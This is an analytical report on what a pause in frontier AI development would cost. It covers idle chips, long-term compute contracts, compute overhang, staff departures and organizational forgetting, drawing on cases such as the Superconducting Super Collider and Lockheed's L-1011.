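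## Idle chips, depreciation and fixed bills

Even a developer with no rivals would lose money by pausing, because it would keep paying for chips that did no research. Estimates of this loss often mix up three things. Chips lose value over time, whether or not anyone uses them. While they sit idle, the developer misses out on the research or sales they would have produced. Rent, interest and contract payments also still come due.

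Adding together idle chips, depreciation and fixed bills counts the same loss more than once. A developer that owns its chips has already paid for them, and depreciation spreads that price over the years of use. If it rents them, the rent covers the owner's depreciation. In both cases the developer bears the expense whether or not it pauses, so the loss from pausing is the output the chips would have produced. Depreciation and rent give a rough minimum for the value of that output, since a developer would not normally pay more for compute than it expects to gain from it. Separately, a developer without income may not have enough cash to make its fixed payments.

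### What a chip loses with time

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, the larger of Barnett's two figures for training a frontier model. At $35,000 each, they cost $3.5 billion. Companies usually write off such equipment evenly over the years they expect to use it. Over four years, each chip loses about $24 of value a day, or $2.4 million a day for all 100,000. If the developer borrowed the whole sum, it also owes interest. The table uses 8.5 percent, about the rate at which Anthropic's lower-ranking debt seems to trade, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

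| 100,000 chips at $35,000 each | Per day | 11 days | Six months | Two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written off over six years | $1.6 million | $18 million | $290 million | $1.2 billion |
| Over five years | $1.9 million | $21 million | $350 million | $1.4 billion |
| Over four years | $2.4 million | $26 million | $440 million | $1.8 billion |
| Over three years | $3.2 million | $35 million | $580 million | $2.3 billion |
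| Interest at 8.5 percent | $0.8 million | $9 million | $150 million | $600 million |

During an 11-day pause, like OpenAI's in September, chips lose about 1 percent of their purchase price or less on any of these assumptions. During a two-year pause, they lose a third of it if their useful life is six years and two-thirds if it is three.

The big cloud companies disagree about the useful life of a server. In the early 2020s Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all raised their stated figure from three or four years to six, according to theCUBE Research, a technology research firm. Amazon then cut it to five years for some servers from January 2025, giving the pace of AI development as a reason, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta instead extended the stated life of most of its servers to 5.5 years. That accounting change alone lowered its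 depreciation for the first nine months of 2025 by $2.29 billion and raised its net income by $1.96 billion, according to Hudson Labs. Meta has since extended the figure to seven years for some servers that do not run AI, according to the business news site CTech.

Critics think all of these lifespans are too long for AI chips. Fortune (2026) cites one critic, Brightman, who argues that AI hardware becomes obsolete much sooner than the five or six years assumed in company accounts. By his test, a chip's life ends when its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and the cost of capital. theCUBE Research argues that chips first used to train the most demanding models can later do other work, though it still expects faster product cycles to shorten the typical life from six years to five. In the version of its analysis published in SiliconANGLE (2025), it also rejects the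 charge that companies are "cooking the books".

Both sides can be right because they are measuring different things. A $35,000 chip that runs around the clock for five years must earn 80 cents an hour to recover its price. Suppose newer chips push its rent down to 60 cents an hour, while electricity and upkeep cost 30 cents. The purchase was a bad investment, but the owner would keep the chip running because it still earns 30 cents an hour more than it costs to run. An older chip's rent minus its running costs is therefore a better measure of what an idle month wastes than its book value. A developer that resumed work after two years would probably find its chips usable but slow and expensive to run compared with the newest ones.

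Data center buildings hold their value much better than the IT equipment inside them. Epoch AI found that IT equipment made up 57 percent of the growth in Microsoft's physical assets and buildings 39 percent. A developer that pauses but keeps its site therefore preserves a large part of its investment in the data center.

### Bills that continue during a pause

Frontier developers rent much of their compute under contracts that last for years. Anthropic's contracts are the best documented, because it disclosed them when it applied to list its shares. In September, Reuters saw a draft of the filing in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80 percent of that was non-cancelable or due regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The later public filing names deals worth roughly $800 billion, by the count in Tom's Hardware's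 *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Five of them account for most of the near-term bill:

| Supplier | Commitment | Average per month | Can Anthropic leave? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion, in five-year leases | $2.7 billion | No, except on default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion, to July 2033 | $1.3 billion | No, except on Google's serious breach |
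| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | $0.9 billion | No, except on Amazon's serious breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, from November 2026 to May 2033 | $0.6 billion | Only on Microsoft's serious breach or for undelivered capacity |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | $3.1 billion at full delivery | Yes, on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

If Anthropic had taken delivery of everything and then closed completely, it would have no income but would still owe payments on the four contracts it cannot cancel. These cost about $66 billion a year on average, so it would owe about $2 billion for an 11-day closure, $33 billion for six months and $131 billion for two years. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so two years of payments would use up almost all of that before it paid any staff.

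This calculation applies to a future pause, because most of the capacity has not arrived. Anthropic's total compute bill in the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, so a six-month closure at that rate would have been easy to afford. The same closure becomes harder to survive as more capacity arrives. A pause on training alone is far less threatening, since Anthropic would keep its customers. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that pace, which alone would be roughly enough to cover the four contracts.

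The contract terms also affect what a short pause costs. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must pay Amazon the difference if its total spending through April 2036 falls below $110 billion. Unless the contract also sets yearly minimums, Anthropic could use less during a six-month pause and make up the spending later. Under a lease, it would pay rent for the idle months and couldn't use that time later. The SpaceXAI deal is the easiest to leave. Leaving would end the monthly bill, but the developer would lose the chips and face a restart cost if it couldn't get them back when it wanted to resume.

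### Other work for the chips

A pause on training does not have to leave any chips idle. The AI Futures Project suggests using the freed compute to serve customers and do safety research.

According to its accounts, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on compute for paying customers in the first half of 2026 and at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. If it had stopped all training, research and internal use and offered that capacity for sale, it could have served about 3.5 times as much paid work. To cover the cost of that capacity, it would have needed $5.93 billion in extra revenue, 36 percent more than the $16.29 billion it earned, plus whatever it paid partners for the additional sales.

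According to the filing, demand exceeds the compute available, so some customers would have bought more at current prices. A developer can meet this kind of demand within days by raising its usage limits. But nobody outside the company knows whether unmet demand is that large, and selling several times as much would probably require lower prices. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites estimates that a 1 percent price cut raises the use of language models by only slightly more than 1 percent in the short run. At 1.1 percent, selling 3.5 times as much would raise revenue by just 12 percent. For revenue to rise by 36 percent, the figure would have to be about 1.3 percent. Customers may respond more strongly over a longer period, so compute left idle by a six-month pause may be easier to sell than compute left idle by a two-week one.

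Many companies are also not ready to use much more AI. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) describes businesses with a few basic uses, a handful of agents and little of the infrastructure they would need for more. According to the article, Anthropic will be paying for idle computers if demand falls short. A pause would bring that problem forward by adding a large block of capacity all at once.

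The hardware also has to suit the new work. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research or to customers. But Gan points out that, in the same filing, the company warns it may end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. A cluster built for one very large training run may be expensive to use for serving customers.

A paused developer could also rent its chips to someone else. Anthropic says it pays more per unit for short-term compute when it runs short, so the developer might get a good price. But the most eager tenant may be a rival that has not paused. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, already rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic. Renting to a competitor during a pause would recover some money but help that competitor take the developer's lead.

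Safety research is less likely to cover a paused developer's bills, but it may be the reason for the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a developer normally spends 5 percent of its compute on safety and 50 percent on capability research. If it moves all 50 percent to safety, it has 11 times as much safety compute but learns only 2.16 times as fast, because the returns diminish and some learning needs no dedicated compute. If it instead uses all its compute to serve customers, it learns half as fast as normal. Nobody has measured these rates, but they suggest that a paused developer would get most of the benefit by moving part of its compute to safety and selling the rest.

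None of this helps in a full halt. If a government orders every data center to power down, the only saving is electricity, and the figures for depreciation and rent become fair minimum estimates of the loss. A rule can also unintentionally leave some chips idle. The AI Futures Project considers requiring companies to use all their compute for outside customers, in which case any capacity those customers did not want would have to sit idle.

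A public laboratory without customers is an intermediate case. It could use its chips for safety research, or lend them to other scientists if its security rules allowed outsiders in. It would lose no sales during a pause, but it would also have no revenue to cover its costs, which would fall on its public budget.

### Compute that arrives during the pause

A paused developer may come back with more compute than it had when it stopped. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so deliveries of new chips could continue for a year or more after a pause began. Payments under the same contracts would drain the developer's cash during the pause.

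Gan works out how much this helps, assuming that compute doubles every six months. Take a developer that owns 1 unit of compute and devotes half of it to capability research. If it waits a year before starting, it owns 4 units. Half a unit is now one eighth of its total, so it can repeat the research path it would have followed, a year late, and use the other seven eighths for something else. For a delay of $\delta$ months, the share it needs is

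$$\frac{1}{2}\times 2^{-\delta/6}$$

The developer could also put half of its compute into research again and catch up. By the square-root rule in Gan's model, four times the compute would let it work twice as fast as it would have a year earlier. His 18-month scenario starts with AI that automates coding and finishes with AI that surpasses top experts. If the developer pauses for $\delta$ months at the start, it finishes at month

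$$T = 12\log_2\left(2^{18/12} + 2^{\delta/12} - 1\right)$$

This gives the following results:

| Pause at the start | Compute needed to repeat the old path | Delay at the finish if research gets half | Time from resumption to finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | None | 18 months |
| 11 days | 48% | 4 days | 17.8 months |
| Six months | 25% | 2.4 months | 14.4 months |
| One year | 12.5% | 5.2 months | 11.2 months |
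| Two years | 3.1% | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |

On these assumptions, the developer makes up more than half of the time it loses in a one-year pause. But it is still a full year late when it resumes, and a rival can overtake it then.

The six-month doubling time is close to the historical trend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows by a factor of four to five a year, and doubling every six months is a fourfold annual increase. But that estimate describes developers that were racing to train larger models. In Gan's model, compute grows at the same rate whatever the developer does, which he lists among the limits of his analysis. This assumption is reasonable for chips already on order but much weaker over two years, because a developer that is not training has less reason to order more, and its lenders may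 be less willing to pay for them. If deliveries stopped when the pause began, the developer would gain nothing from waiting and would resume with older chips.

### The danger of a sudden jump

Faster progress after a pause is also an argument against pausing. In the table, a two-year pause compresses 18 months of progress into six and a half months. Critics call the stored capacity a compute overhang and worry that AI would then improve too quickly for developers and governments to test each new model or react to it. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists this overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* describes the feared result as a "more explosive" later deployment. The AI Futures Project, which favors slowing down, has a similar concern about compute left unused under an international agreement.

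The size of the jump would depend on what else stops. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post, separates unused potential in investment, hardware and software, and examines how fast a developer could use up each one. It concludes that if powerful AI is close, pausing work on software efficiency could greatly increase the top speed of later progress, partly because developers could run more AI researchers from the start.

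But if a one-year pause stopped research while chips kept accumulating, it would preserve less than half of a normal year's progress, by the estimates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In those estimates, more chips, better algorithms and better training methods together improve the best models as much as if compute grew more than 30-fold each year. Thirtyfold growth is 4.9 doublings, and chips account for about 2.2 of them. The rest of the progress would still require research after the pause, although the extra chips would speed up that research.

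A faster climb may not be more dangerous, either. Gan compares a developer that pauses for 12 months at the start of his scenario with one that never pauses. Even assuming that safety research achieves nothing, he finds that the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the developer waits with a fairly weak model and then spends less time with each of the dangerous ones. If the pause begins after about month 13, the model the developer waits with is dangerous enough that the pause raises the risk. The result depends on the assumption that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly risk from taking new steps. People who worry about an overhang expect the risk to rise faster, because haste leads to mistakes, so Gan's calculation does not address their concern.

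A developer could avoid the jump by using only the one eighth of its compute needed to repeat the old path. It would have to hold back just after losing a year to its rivals, so an agreement or a regulator would probably have to enforce the limit. Governments could also limit chip purchases during the pause, but that would slow the resumption too. Supporters of a pause therefore cannot assume both that new chips will make up for lost time and that progress will resume at its old pace.

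The problem grows with the length of the pause. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* examines Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal under which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. If compute kept doubling every six months, they would restart with about 1,000 times as much as they had when they stopped.

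## Staff who leave during a pause

A developer's staff can resign during a pause, even though the chips it has on order keep arriving. AI companies lose and hire people all the time, so departures do lasting damage only if the pause makes hard-to-replace staff leave faster or stops the company from hiring others like them.

### Who is hard to replace

A developer can hire many of its engineers from the wider software industry. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer lists Google, Meta, the payments company Stripe and the data company Databricks among the main sources of recruits for both Anthropic and OpenAI. People who have run the largest training runs are much scarcer, because few organizations have carried one out. Barnett's remark that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier applies mainly to this group.

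Some of the staff who are hard to replace are not researchers. Three leaders of Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, left for Meta between April and July 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路*, 2026). Replacements for such people need months to learn the project, and some of what their predecessors knew was never written down.

### Why people might go

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which employees usually earn over several years. Suppose an engineer will earn $2 million in shares over the next two years if development continues. During a pause, she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the shares will lose half their value, so she expects to earn $1.5 million. Before the pause, she would have turned down a rival's offer of $1.7 million, but now it is better than staying. If she were confident of an early restart and put the chance of that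 loss at 10 percent, she would expect to earn $1.9 million and would stay.

When Meta was staffing its Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg personally approached people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He said his staff were staying anyway. He has an interest in saying so, but many researchers probably do care about more than pay. Someone who joined a lab to work on the most capable models has less reason to stay once the lab stops training them. A pause that lets research and internal use of models continue would weaken that motive much less than a full closure would.

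Uncertainty alone can also drive people away. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) found that when federal research grants to US university laboratories lapsed temporarily, staff in laboratories with a single major grant were more likely to leave, and their earnings fell by 20 percent relative to others'. There was no change in laboratories with several grants. A developer that keeps selling its models during a pause is more like the laboratories with several grants, because it can go on paying everyone. A government project that depends on one appropriation is at greater risk of losing staff.

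### How quickly teams break up

If a share $m$ of the staff leaves each month, the share remaining after $t$ months is $(1-m)^t$. If each person decides independently, the probability that a team of $n$ people is still complete is $(1-m)^{nt}$. The table compares departure rates of 2 percent and 6 percent a month.

| Length of pause | Staff remaining at 2% a month | Team of five complete | Staff remaining at 6% a month | Team of five complete |
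| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 days | 99% | 96% | 98% | 89% |
| Six months | 89% | 55% | 69% | 16% |
| One year | 78% | 30% | 48% | 2% |
| Two years | 62% | 9% | 23% | under 0.1% |

The 2 percent rate is a little above what AI companies have experienced in normal times. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, measured how many employees stayed for two years, and Fortune (2025) published the results. The people concerned had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. A constant monthly rate that fits each result gives the following:

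| Company | Still there after two years | Departures per month | Team of five complete after a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 0.9% | 57% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.0% | 54% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 1.7% | 37% |
| Meta | 64% | 1.8% | 33% |

At OpenAI's rate, most teams of five lose somebody within a year even when work continues, so developers are used to replacing one member while the others carry on. A paused developer has a serious problem when so many people leave that nobody remains to train their replacements. The 6 percent rate is an assumption. The SignalFire figures are old, and Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that the short histories of OpenAI and Anthropic make their retention hard to judge.

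The assumption of a constant rate may also be wrong. In the university study, gaps longer than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that people decide early. If AI staff behaved the same way, the table would understate the losses from a short pause and overstate those from a long one. But AI companies would presumably keep paying salaries, so their staff could afford to wait before deciding whether to leave.

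People also tend to leave together, as the three Stargate leaders did. In the extreme case where a team's five members all stay or all leave, a 2 percent monthly chance of leaving gives a 78 percent chance that the whole team is still there after a year and a 22 percent chance that everyone has gone. If each member decided independently, those chances would be 30 percent and about 0.05 percent. Group departures therefore damage fewer teams, but the damaged teams may be impossible to rebuild.

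The average departure rate also doesn't show who leaves. People with the most job offers can leave soonest. Suppose 20 of a developer's 100 researchers are in high demand and leave at 6 percent a month, while the other 80 leave at 1 percent. The average starts at 2 percent. After a year about 80 researchers remain, but only nine or ten of the 20 are among them. This would not happen if the people in greatest demand also had the most to lose by leaving, such as large amounts of unvested shares. The people in greatest demand are also not always the most important to a restart. A specialist in one developer's own training software may be irreplaceable there but of modest interest to other employers.

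### Departures and hiring at AI companies

A hiring freeze during a pause can shrink the staff even if nobody leaves sooner than planned. In the third quarter of 2026, Google DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from about 12 in the spring of 2023, according to data from the firm Zeki in Fortune (2026). A developer with that ratio grows by about one person for every departure, but would shrink by one if it froze hiring. The ratios for 2025 were 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic, so a freeze would interrupt much faster growth at the last two.

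On a Friday in November 2023, OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following week, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered Altman a job. The letter said Microsoft would hire all of them. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back in charge within five days, so nobody knows how many would have left. But the episode shows that a board with the formal power to stop a program may be unable to use it if most of the staff object and a rival will hire them all.

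In 2026, OpenAI downgraded or shut several side projects, including video generation and a unit for AI in science, while the rest of its work continued. The leaders of those two projects were among at least 11 senior people who left between April and mid-July, according to 凤凰网. The timing suggests that people leave when their own work ends, but 凤凰网's article does not establish why each person left, and one executive, Fidji Simo, stepped down for health reasons. All of these departures came before the pauses OpenAI announced in August, so a high number of departures later in the year would not by itself show that the pauses caused them.

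Safety staff also matter, because they do much of the work that a pause makes time for. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three of them, including two who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. They say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They also warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. If they are right, a developer could keep all the engineers it needs for a restart and still lose safety staff it needs during the pause.

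### Staff who want a slower pace

Some employees might stay because of a pause. On July 28, 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and more than 1,200 a day later. Signers made up about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to an estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Senior people signed at a higher rate than others.

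Signatories include people whose own work a training pause would stop, such as Jason Teplitz, who leads pretraining systems at OpenAI. David Clyde, who works on pretraining there, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. A pause would probably not make him leave.

Support for the letter is weaker evidence about a pause by one company. The letter does not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Its signatories accept that stopping alone is not viable for any company, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dylan Moore of OpenAI, for example, said that the United States should avoid slowing down while its competitors advance. Signatories were not asked whether a pause would affect their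 decision to stay, and about 90 percent of Anthropic's staff and 97 percent of OpenAI's did not sign.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who signed the letter, left out of the opposite worry, that development was too fast. He resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. KJZZ reported that the Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. A long pause might keep people like him, though Anthropic's short, partial pause that summer was evidently not enough to keep him.

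### The Superconducting Super Collider

The best-documented case of a large technical staff whose work suddenly stopped is the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas. Congress voted to end the project in October 1993, after it had cost about $2 billion. Nearly 2,000 of its 2,100 scientists, engineers, technicians and other staff received termination notices before Christmas, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994). *Federal Research* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists 2,595 people eligible for severance because it includes workers at the contractors' magnet plants. They were to get 60 days' pay, $15,000 and continued insurance, at a total cost of $78 million, or about $30,000 each.

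A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, looked for ways to reuse the site and wanted to keep as few as 100 well-chosen scientists and engineers who understood the magnets and computers. This was about 5 percent of the staff and would cost $20 million to $30 million a year. The committee warned that some of the best people were already leaving and that the chance to keep a core team would pass within months. Because it was arguing for funding and gave no figures on who had left, its warning is only modest evidence that the most employable staff leave first.

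Former staff of the cancelled supercollider had very different job prospects. Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois, planned to hire 18 of the project's 150 high-energy physicists. Harvard professors who had worked on the collider could mostly return to other projects, but two engineers there lost their jobs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives*. Two dozen Russian physicists who had moved to Texas had some of the worst prospects, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Working on SSC Face a Dim Future*.

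The last of the project's 190 physicists with doctorates left in June 1995. *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (Physics Today, 1995) repeats a 1994 estimate from the journal Science that about half of the physicists had found work outside physics. The project's deputy director took a chair at Carnegie Mellon University. Jim Dunlea, who had worked on one of the detectors, joined a consulting firm and went to work at Fidelity Investments. George Yost, a former project leader, taught himself to program in Visual BASIC and hoped to live on contract work. The estimate covers only the physicists, who were less than a tenth of the workforce, and none of these accounts traces where the engineers, technicians and office staff went.

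Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider permanently, so its staff had no reason to wait for work to resume. An AI developer that paused but kept its staff on full pay and named a restart date would probably lose far fewer of them. If the pause went on for a long time without a restart date, employees might come to treat it as a cancellation.

### One developer's pause and a general pause

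When one developer pauses alone, its staff can do the same work elsewhere. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60 percent went to three competitors (25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI), according to Fortune. A move to a competitor affects a developer's lead twice, because the developer loses a researcher and the competitor gains one. If two developers have 100 researchers each and ten move from one to the other, the first has 90 and the second 110, a gap of 20. If the ten left AI research altogether, the gap would be ten.

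A general pause removes most of those jobs. Many collider physicists hoped to work on the Large Hadron Collider, but it did not exist yet, and a large share of them left physics. AI researchers would have more choices, because most proposals for a general pause let companies keep using existing models and doing safety research. Researchers could move to either kind of work and keep some of the relevant skills. All developers would lose people, so none would necessarily fall behind the others, but any country or company outside the agreement could recruit from all of them.

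Rehiring also differs between the two kinds of pause. A developer that paused alone has to win staff back from rivals that have given them new shares and current work. After a general pause, no rival has been employing them on frontier training, so every developer can make them offers at the same time. Those who have spent several years in another profession may not want to return, and those who do will be out of practice.

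## How an organization loses know-how

A developer that keeps all its staff through a pause can still come back less able, because people and teams get worse at work they stop doing or do less often. Economists call this loss of accumulated experience organizational forgetting. Their estimates from aircraft factories, wartime shipyards and ambulance services range from losing nearly all experience within a year to losing none.

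### The forgetting equation

In 1936 T. P. Wright reported that aircraft took less labor to build as a factory completed more of them. Economists describe the pattern with a learning curve:

$$L = A E^{\theta}$$

Here $L$ is the labor needed to build one unit, $A$ is the labor needed for the first unit, and $E$ is experience, traditionally the number of units built so far. The exponent $\theta$ is negative, so each doubling of experience cuts labor by the same proportion, $1-2^{\theta}$, called the learning rate. At Wright's rate of 20 percent, a factory that needed 100 hours for its first plane would need 80 for its second and 64 for its fourth.

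In this version experience can only grow, so a factory that closed for ten years would resume exactly where it left off. Argote, Beckman and Epple dropped that assumption in their 1990 study of wartime shipyards and let part of the stock fade every month:

$$E_t = rE_{t-1} + q_{t-1}$$

This month's experience equals a retained fraction $r$ of last month's experience plus last month's output $q$.

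In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard applied this equation to Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, using complete labor records for 238 of the 250 planes built between 1970 and 1984. Labor per plane fell to 226,000 hours for the 112th, about one-sixth of what the first had taken, and then began to rise. The traditional curve fits the first 112 planes well but cannot produce a rise. Letting experience fade in the model reduced the unexplained variation by more than three-quarters. Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept 96 percent of its experience from one month to the next, or 61 percent over a year.

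After $n$ months without output, labor per unit is higher by a factor of $r^{\theta n}$. The table uses 96 percent for $r$ and about −0.62 for $\theta$, which corresponds to a learning rate of 35 percent, the low end of Benkard's range. The last column assumes that the factory produced steadily for many years before it stopped and returns at once to its old rate of output.

| Time without output | Experience left | Labor per unit at restart | Labor per unit a year after restart |
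| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 days | 99% | 1.01 times the old level | 1.01 |
| Six months | 78% | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| One year | 61% | 1.36 | 1.18 |
| Two years | 38% | 1.84 | 1.35 |

Recovery is slow because the factory regains experience only by building planes. These figures are an extrapolation, since Lockheed cut production from as many as 42 planes a year to as few as four but never closed the line for a year.

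Some of the experience was also specific to one version of the plane. In 1978 Lockheed began building a version of the L-1011 with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors. Only about 70 percent of its experience with the older versions carried over, and Benkard calculates that the first plane of the new type took about 25 percent more labor than one of the old type would have.

### How fast organizations forget

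Benkard estimated slower forgetting than the earlier studies of shipyards and service franchises. Those had put monthly retention at 75 to 85 percent, which would leave between 3 and 14 percent of experience after a year. He still thought the rate he found seemed "quite high" and looked for reasons. One was a union contract that let senior workers move into vacancies and, during layoffs, take the jobs of junior colleagues. A single opening could change as many as ten people's jobs, so even workers who stayed often had to learn new tasks. AI developers have no such rule, which is a reason to expect them to forget more slowly than Lockheed did.

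The estimates for the shipyards that built Liberty ships, American cargo vessels of the Second World War, have held up less well. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used original records from the National Archives, which let him account for changes in the mix of ships and try other forms of the learning curve. He found much less forgetting than the earlier studies had, and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero".

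Thompson had already questioned how much the shipbuilders learned. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) found that output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, rose as the yard added equipment and as quality fell. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. Researchers who leave equipment and quality out of a model will attribute the whole gain to experience, and may then mistake a later drop in output per worker for forgetting. But because the yards were building ships for a war, their records can show that experience lasts while work continues, but are poor evidence of what a yard would have remembered after a year's closure.

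Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, make a similar objection about aircraft. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on the costs of the MD-80 airliner as economists at McDonnell Douglas, and they knew that assembly was delayed when parts ran short or when airlines with grounded planes asked the factory to pull replacement parts from unfinished ones. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, explains that once they included shortages, groundings and strikes, their model tracked the MD-80's costs closely without assuming any forgetting. For the L-1011, Benkard's own case, they had no Lockheed data on shortages and used a substitute measure, so their challenge there is weaker.

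They also looked at costs before and after strikes at both companies. Supervisors and managers took the strikers' places on the line. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to their usual level. Benkard also found that a three-month strike at Lockheed in late 1977 had little effect, although production was already very low.

Strikes are a weak test of forgetting, however. Benkard's equation implies that three months without output would leave 88 percent of experience and raise labor per plane by about 8 percent, which other changes in cost could easily hide. The quick recovery is better evidence against the equation, which implies that about three-quarters of that increase should have remained six months later. But the managers who filled in had kept practicing. The strikes therefore suggest that a short stop does little lasting harm when people who know the process keep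 working, but they don't show what happens when those people stop too.

The rival explanations, parts shortages and lost know-how, are hard to tell apart because both predict trouble when production speeds up. Lockheed's labor per plane and its output both reached their second peak in 1980. A factory that speeds up quickly is likely to run short of parts just when it needs former workers it cannot get back. Hiring makes this worse. In *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, a detailed study of one firm, López and Suñé found that inexperienced recruits diluted the firm's knowledge, so productivity could fall even as total output grew. A developer that restarted quickly could face both shortages and inexperienced staff, whichever explains Lockheed's costs.

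The disagreement matters little for a pause of a few weeks but a great deal for a year-long pause. At a 35 percent learning rate, a year-long pause would leave labor per unit unchanged under Thompson's lowest estimate and raise it by 36 percent under Benkard's estimate. At 85 percent monthly retention, the best case in the older studies, labor per unit would more than triple.

### Departures and fading skill

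Benkard had only company-wide data, so he could not tell how much of Lockheed's loss came from workers who left and how much from workers who stayed but got rusty. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two using records of ambulance calls in Mississippi that identified the paramedic on every call. They studied calls to injured patients between 2001 and 2005, and used records back to 1991 to work out each paramedic's experience. They measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at a hospital, which averaged 36 minutes.

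The ambulance companies kept about 70 percent of their experience from one three-month period to the next, so about a quarter of it remained after a year. Over three months, they kept 77 percent of the experience of paramedics who stayed and only 37 percent for those who left. Departures accounted for about 62 percent of the forgetting, and fading skill accounted for the other 38 percent.

Keeping everyone on the payroll therefore protects know-how less than it seems to. If a company lost no staff but its crews attended no calls, retaining 77 percent of its experience each quarter would leave it with 35 percent after a year, compared with 24 percent for a company with normal turnover.

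Losing experience does not always reduce performance much, though. A paramedic with 50 percent more experience was only about 40 seconds faster. By the study's main estimates, a paramedic who attended no trauma calls for a year would lose about three-quarters of their experience but take only about 5 percent longer, or roughly two minutes. Another of the study's estimates adds about one second for each idle day, or six minutes over a year if the effect kept building. Aircraft assembly has a much steeper learning curve, so the same loss of experience reduces performance more. Nobody has published a comparable curve for the teams that train frontier AI models, and without one we can't infer much from a forgetting rate about how badly a pause would hurt them.

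David and Brachet also tested whether related work keeps a skill fresh. They found little sign that experience with stroke or heart attack calls made paramedics faster at injury calls, even though the calls can involve some of the same procedures. At Lockheed, by contrast, most experience carried over between two versions of the L-1011 plane. It is unclear whether small training runs are similar enough to the largest ones to keep engineers' skills fresh during a pause.

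The ambulance figures may also transfer poorly to AI engineers, who work in larger teams with shared code and can often cover for a colleague who is out of practice. An ambulance crew of two does most of the job itself, and the dispatcher has to send whichever crew is nearest, so the company has little chance to make up for a weak paramedic.

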